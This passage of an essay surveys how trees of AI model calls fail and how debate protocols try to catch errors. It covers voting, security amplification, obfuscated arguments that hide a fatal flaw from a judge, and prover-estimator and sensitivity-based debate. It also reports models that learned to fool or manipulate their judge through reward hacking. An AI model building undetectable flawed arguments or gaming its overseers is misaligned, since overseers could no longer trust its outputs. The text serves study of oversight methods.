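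Several checks of the same answer can achieve that if their mistakes are independent. If five such judges examine each answer and all five must approve it, only one wrong answer in 100,000 gets through, but 14% of the right ones are rejected. If three approvals are enough, 0.9% of wrong answers get through and only 0.03% of right ones are rejected. Liu and colleagues show that unanimous approval becomes rare in longer chains, which need more checks per step, so requiring it takes increasingly more computation. Requiring only a majority avoids this problem if each check is accurate enough.

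Once a wrong result passes the check, every later attempt builds on it. A system that saves results therefore needs a way to reopen any that later evidence contradicts.

Liu and colleagues gave models pairs of unrelated mathematics problems, which doesn't test this procedure directly. Four DeepSeek models solved the second problem 36.2% of the time with nothing from the first problem in the prompt, 57.2% with the first problem's answer, and 58.3% with both its answer and its reasoning. Because the problems were unrelated, the gain can't come from reusing a result that the second problem needed. The instructions also differed between the prompts, which may explain much of the gain.

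### The Six Sigma Agent

The Six Sigma Agent, which Patel and colleagues built for business tasks such as checking invoices, is named after a manufacturing standard of 3.4 defects per million. It splits a task into small actions, runs each action through five calls to various models, and groups answers with similar meanings before counting the votes. If the vote is too close, it adds more calls, up to 13. Patel and colleagues report that this lowers the failure rate per action from 5% to 3.4 per million.

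That figure appears to be calculated rather than measured. The paper's appendix derives it from the formula for independent votes but gets the result wrong, since 13 independent votes, each with a 5% failure rate, give about 1.0 wrong majority per million. By the 3/n rule, measuring a rate no higher than 3.4 per million would take about 880,000 graded actions without a failure.

The system also doesn't always use 13 votes. If four or five of the first five votes agree on a wrong answer, the system accepts it without collecting more. Assuming that errors are independent and, as a worst case, that wrong votes always agree, this alone happens 30 times per million actions. The stated rule is even weaker. It accepts any answer with 60% of the votes, so three wrong votes out of five are enough, which happens about 1,200 times per million actions.

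The paper's own figures make it doubtful that calls fail independently. If each call failed independently 5% of the time, two or more of the first five would be wrong in 2.3% of actions, but about 11% of votes were contested. Some actions were probably much harder or more ambiguous than others. Patel and colleagues also report a correlation of about 0.08 between errors of models from different families. With that correlation, their formula for correlated errors allows about 4,000 failures per million, over a thousand times the headline figure.

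Solving Patel and colleagues' formula correctly for 13 votes gives a maximum tolerable correlation of about 0.00005, whereas they conclude that the system could tolerate about 0.99. They acknowledge that voting can't correct mistakes that all the models share, but with a correlation of 0.08, those mistakes would account for nearly all of the remaining failures.

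## Rare bad inputs and arguments with no findable flaw

Voting can't correct a mistake that every copy of a model makes on the same input. If such inputs are rare, they hardly change a node's average failure rate, but a large tree may still contain some.

Suppose a tree searches for the best design for a machine part. It generates candidates, has a node score each one, and returns the highest-scoring one. The node scores almost every design correctly, but one candidate in a million is a useless design that gets a perfect score, which no other design gets.

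| Candidates | Chance that the search returns a useless design |
|---|---|
| 13 | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

With ten million candidates, the search almost always fails, even though the node's failure rate is only 0.0001%. Scoring the winner again doesn't help, because the node gives that useless design a perfect score every time. If the node failed at random, a useless design would get a second perfect score only once in a million times. The direction of the error also matters, since wrongly giving a low score to one good design in a million would hardly affect the search.

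### Security amplification

Christiano described this problem in 2016 alongside reliability amplification, which deals with failures that happen by chance. He proposed measuring a system's security by how hard it is to find an input on which it behaves badly, not by how common such inputs are. If finding one takes more computation than anyone has, nobody will come across one in practice.

Two models can have the same failure rate but very different security. Suppose each fails on one random input in a million. The first fails on inputs with nothing in common, so an attacker has to try about a million inputs to find a failure. The second fails whenever a certain phrase appears, and an attacker who tries out phrases finds it after 500 attempts. A tree of model calls that searches for high scores can find such weaknesses without an attacker.

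Security amplification means combining calls to a system into a new system that is much harder to attack. Christiano wanted each round of amplification to multiply the difficulty. If an attack takes 100 million attempts at first, four rounds that each make it 100 times harder raise the number to 10¹⁶, while four rounds that each add 100 million attempts raise it only to 500 million.

To make this precise, Christiano defined the complexity of a question Q as

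k(Q) = −log μ(Q),

where μ(Q) is the chance that a person who picks questions at random, without bad intentions, would pick Q. With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in a million picks has a complexity of about 20 bits. The plan depends on the simplest harmful question being more complex than the questions that are too simple to split. A group could then break any complex question into pieces that are each too simple to do harm, so an attack on the group would have to be more complex than an attack on one person.

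This requires that splitting makes questions simpler. "When did it happen?" can be part of many larger questions, so someone who sees only that part can't tell which question it came from. Christiano calculated that if each question has 16 parts, a part is simpler than the original question if the original accounts for less than 1/32 of the total probability of all the questions the part could have come from. So the part has to leave out about five bits of information.

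Christiano suggested searching for harmful questions directly. Ten people who each write a question every 30 seconds produce about two million a year. If they look for attacks, they might find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as by picking questions at random, so their search could be equivalent to trying 100 million random questions. He felt fairly safe assuming that 100 million random questions would contain no attack on a careful person, but not that 10³⁰ would contain none.

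A useful metric for rare bad inputs is the number of attempts before the first failure, reported with the search method and its budget. If a search finds nothing, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound on that method's success rate per attempt, but not on what a better method could find.

### Meta-execution and the objections to it

The proposed way to split inputs was meta-execution, in which no copy of the person or model sees the whole input. Christiano's example is a person who fails badly on reading the phrase "not playing solitaire". One copy reads a single word and answers questions about it. Another works with a message such as "the sentence with the list of words [x]", where [x] points to the copies that have read the words. Together they can work out what the sentence means without any copy reading the phrase. The copies can also vary their wording at random, which makes it harder for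 an attacker to get one copy to write the phrase to another.

A false argument that convinces everyone who reads it is harder to deal with. The copies would have to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises while seeing only descriptions of both. Christiano thought it quite likely that people can't evaluate arguments this way.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written widely on AI alignment, objected that some abilities, such as a translator's feel for a language, are lost when a task is split. Christiano accepted this loss, even if the group could eventually only recommend a dictionary. He hoped that people limited to simple questions could still form arbitrarily capable groups, which could then relearn the lost skills from outside information.

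Dai later extended the objection to safety. People's sense of what it means to help someone and leave them in control may also work only when they see the whole situation, so splitting the work into harmless pieces could remove the judgement that made the people trustworthy.

Other readers doubted that safe pieces make a safe whole. One pointed out that the copies can together carry out any computation, so the system may remain vulnerable to a malicious input even if no copy is. Another compared the scheme to a bureaucracy, which can behave badly even if everyone in it behaves well. Christiano had described a similar risk, in which one copy works out what the user wants, another works out which action best achieves it, and together they pursue a goal in a way that neither would have approved. He later added a note that meta-execution can't work on its own, though he still found the basic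 approach plausible.

### Obfuscated arguments

A tree can also fail without anyone being able to trace the failure to a node, even though everyone knows it has failed. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported such failures from experiments with debate, a method in which two debaters defend opposing answers before a judge who knows less than they do. In each round, the debaters break their arguments into smaller claims and continue with only one, until they reach a claim the judge can decide directly. A debate therefore follows one path through a tree of claims, and the honest debater has to steer it towards a flaw in the other's argument.

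People took all the roles, and the questions were about physics. The judges had passed a test of critical reasoning but had got at least one easy physics problem wrong. Barnes and Christiano changed the rules several times to stop evasive or ambiguous answers. They found that a dishonest debater could still often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument and believe one exists for every physics question they studied. They did not test systematically whether other experts could find the errors.

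In one general recipe, the debater picks a related claim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer is wrong, then argues that the claim is true and supports the answer. After many repetitions, the argument rests on many plausible claims, some of them false.

An example from logic shows why the error is so hard to find. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that is 50% likely to be true and makes two claims:

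- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, the first claim is false. If A is true, the second claim is false, because F is false. Exactly one of the two is therefore false, but someone who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which. The debater can split each claim again in the same way, and exactly one claim will still be false. After ten rounds, the argument has 1,024 claims, each of which is 99.9% likely to be true, but the conclusion is certainly unsupported.

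Each of the argument's 1,024 claims is false about 0.1% of the time. If errors were independent, 37% of such arguments would contain no false claim, but this one always contains exactly one. Because no two claims are ever false together, the probability of an error reaches the union bound of 1,024 × 1/1,024, or 100%. If the claims were always all true or all false, the same failure rate per claim would leave the argument free of errors 99.9% of the time.

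A judge who checks 100 of the 1,024 claims at random has a 10% chance of finding the false one. The honest debater can say that an error exists somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long and correct argument. Correct arguments in the experiments were also long. Two partial examples each had about 30 nodes, with less than half of the tree laid out. To side with the honest debater on a final claim, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano consider unreasonable to expect.

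A commenter suggested having both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, so that each could quote unsupported passages from the other's. Barnes replied that this works only for arguments short enough to write out. Another suggestion was to debate whether an argument looks obfuscated. An expert may sense that an approach is needlessly messy, but this sense often comes from having solved many problems and is hard to justify to a judge.

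Barnes and Christiano conclude that an argument can be trusted only if it is short enough for random checks to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws. In the comments below the post, Barnes explains that iterated amplification has the same problem. A model may split a question into parts that it can't answer reliably, and nobody can always tell the resulting tree of questions from a good one without examining all of it.

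### How sensitive a conclusion is to its parts

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) defines a measure of robustness. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors depend on one another. This definition comes from the July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

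The table gives the smallest possible ρ for conclusions that depend on nine answers.

| Rule for the conclusion | ρ | Highest failure rate if each answer is wrong 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| All nine have to be right | 9 | 18% |
| Majority, with nine true answers of yes | 1.8 | 3.6% |
| Majority, with six yes and three no | 3 | 6% |
| Majority, with five yes and four no | 5 | 10% |

When all nine true answers are yes, at least five must be wrong to change the majority, so ρ is 9/5, but when only five are yes, one error can change it. A vote's sensitivity therefore depends on how close it is as well as on the rule. In task B, the verdict on the drug, there are two layers of votes, each with a ρ of 3/2. Their product is 2.25, and 2.25 × 2% gives the earlier upper limit of 4.5% for leaves that can fail together in any pattern.

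If a developer reports ρ along with the nodes' failure rates, users can put an upper limit on the whole tree's failure rate without assuming that nodes fail independently. Calculating ρ requires an exact rule for combining the answers. Without one, the developer can change some intermediate outputs and replay the rest of the run to see whether the conclusion changes, but this may miss the most damaging combination of errors.

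### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues use stability to design a debate in which obfuscated arguments give no advantage. The prover, Alice, answers a question and defends her answer. The estimator, Bob, only has to give probabilities and doesn't need to find the flaw.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the true answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward that depends on how well they agree.
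2. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. Alice states whether Bob's earlier probability for the current claim was too high, too low or about right. The system compares it with the probability that follows from his new estimates, and Alice gains if she named the direction of the difference correctly and loses if she named the wrong one. Bob's payoff is the opposite of hers.
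4. Alice picks a subclaim, and the debate continues with it. At the last level, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new estimates.

In symbols, Alice's reward in step 3 is

a × (m − p) / ρᵏ,

where k is the number of levels left and p is Bob's earlier probability. Alice's choice a is 1 for too low, −1 for too high and 0 for about right. The system draws a set of true and false subclaims according to Bob's new estimates, and m is 1 if the current claim follows from them and 0 if it doesn't. The possible reward grows by a factor of ρ with each level.

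Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can assign each subclaim a 90% probability of being true and still assign zero probability to all ten being true, which is consistent with his low probability for the main claim. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 10 percentage points, so she gains little.

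The honest prover needs stability because Bob can give the same estimates when all ten subclaims are true. He would then be completely wrong about the main claim but only 10 points off on each subclaim. With a stable split, a large error about the main claim requires a larger error about at least one subclaim. An honest Alice can follow that error down the tree, and her later gains outweigh her earlier losses because rewards grow with each level.

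Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a tree with d levels. If Alice can answer all the subquestions and her split is stable, she can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever Bob does. For any strategy of Alice's, there is also a strategy for Bob that keeps her average reward to at most

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where η can be as small as desired if Bob uses more computation. Honest answers therefore pay best on average when stable arguments exist. The limit on Alice's reward holds even when her split isn't stable, so the protocol rejects some true arguments along with the false ones. It doesn't solve the original problem of distinguishing a long honest argument from an obfuscated one.

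The proof also doesn't provide a practical way to train Bob. It shows that a strategy of limited size exists, but it constructs that strategy with a procedure that needs the true answers. The bound on the strategy's size contains the factor q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims and 11 billion for ten.

### Checking an argument by sampling

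*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in her judgments, and Alice loses if it is too sensitive. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, and they repeat the process with that subclaim until a human can judge the result.

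Bob chooses the probabilities by giving each subclaim a weight. Every set of errors that would change the conclusion must have a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the sum of all weights as small as possible. The smallest possible sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the smallest ρ for which the split is stable. Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking one she answered wrongly.

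Li and colleagues use the example of a claim that is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that two thirds do, ρ is about 4, so if the claim is false, checking one of those papers at random finds a false statement at least about a quarter of the time. If she says that only 50 do, ρ is 50, and Bob can reject the argument as too sensitive.

Over d levels, each debate catches a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels, 99 subclaims per split and a ρ of 4, this minimum is one in 64, so 191 debates catch a wrong answer at least 95% of the time, even though the full tree has 970,299 leaves. This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate only guarantees good results on average. Bob also doesn't need to know which subclaims are false.

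The savings disappear when every subclaim has to be true, because ρ is then 99 and a debate may catch an error only one time in 970,299. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it relies only on human judgements and uses no information about how people reach them, because the number of judgements has to grow in proportion to ρᵈ. Mathematical proofs are sensitive in this way, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving them to a proof checker and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

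### Training experiments

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on questions about long reading passages, with larger models judging the final claims. Provers and estimators with 1 to 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement. In the runs with the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate with a larger model, the subclaims drifted away from the original claim and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% throughout.

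Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what models learn in training. That may be right, but they also used small models, shallow trees and unreliable judgements, so the experiment can't separate these causes. They included no arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they didn't test whether the protocol prevents obfuscation.

A simpler form of debate has had better results. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by Brown-Cohen and Kenton at Google DeepMind, describes training in which one model solves a mathematics problem, another criticises the solution, and a third judges it. When the solver was trained without a critic, it learned to fool the judge, and its accuracy rose and then fell. With the critic, accuracy levelled off above that peak, closing about 45% of the gap to training with the true answers.

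The critic also learned to manipulate the judge by using capital letters and calling flaws "catastrophic". Brown-Cohen and Kenton limited the length of its criticism because accuracy collapsed in preliminary runs without a limit. They acknowledge that the limit may also exclude substantial objections. Their debates don't split a solution into subclaims and follow one down a tree, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show whether debate can expose a flaw that neither model can locate.
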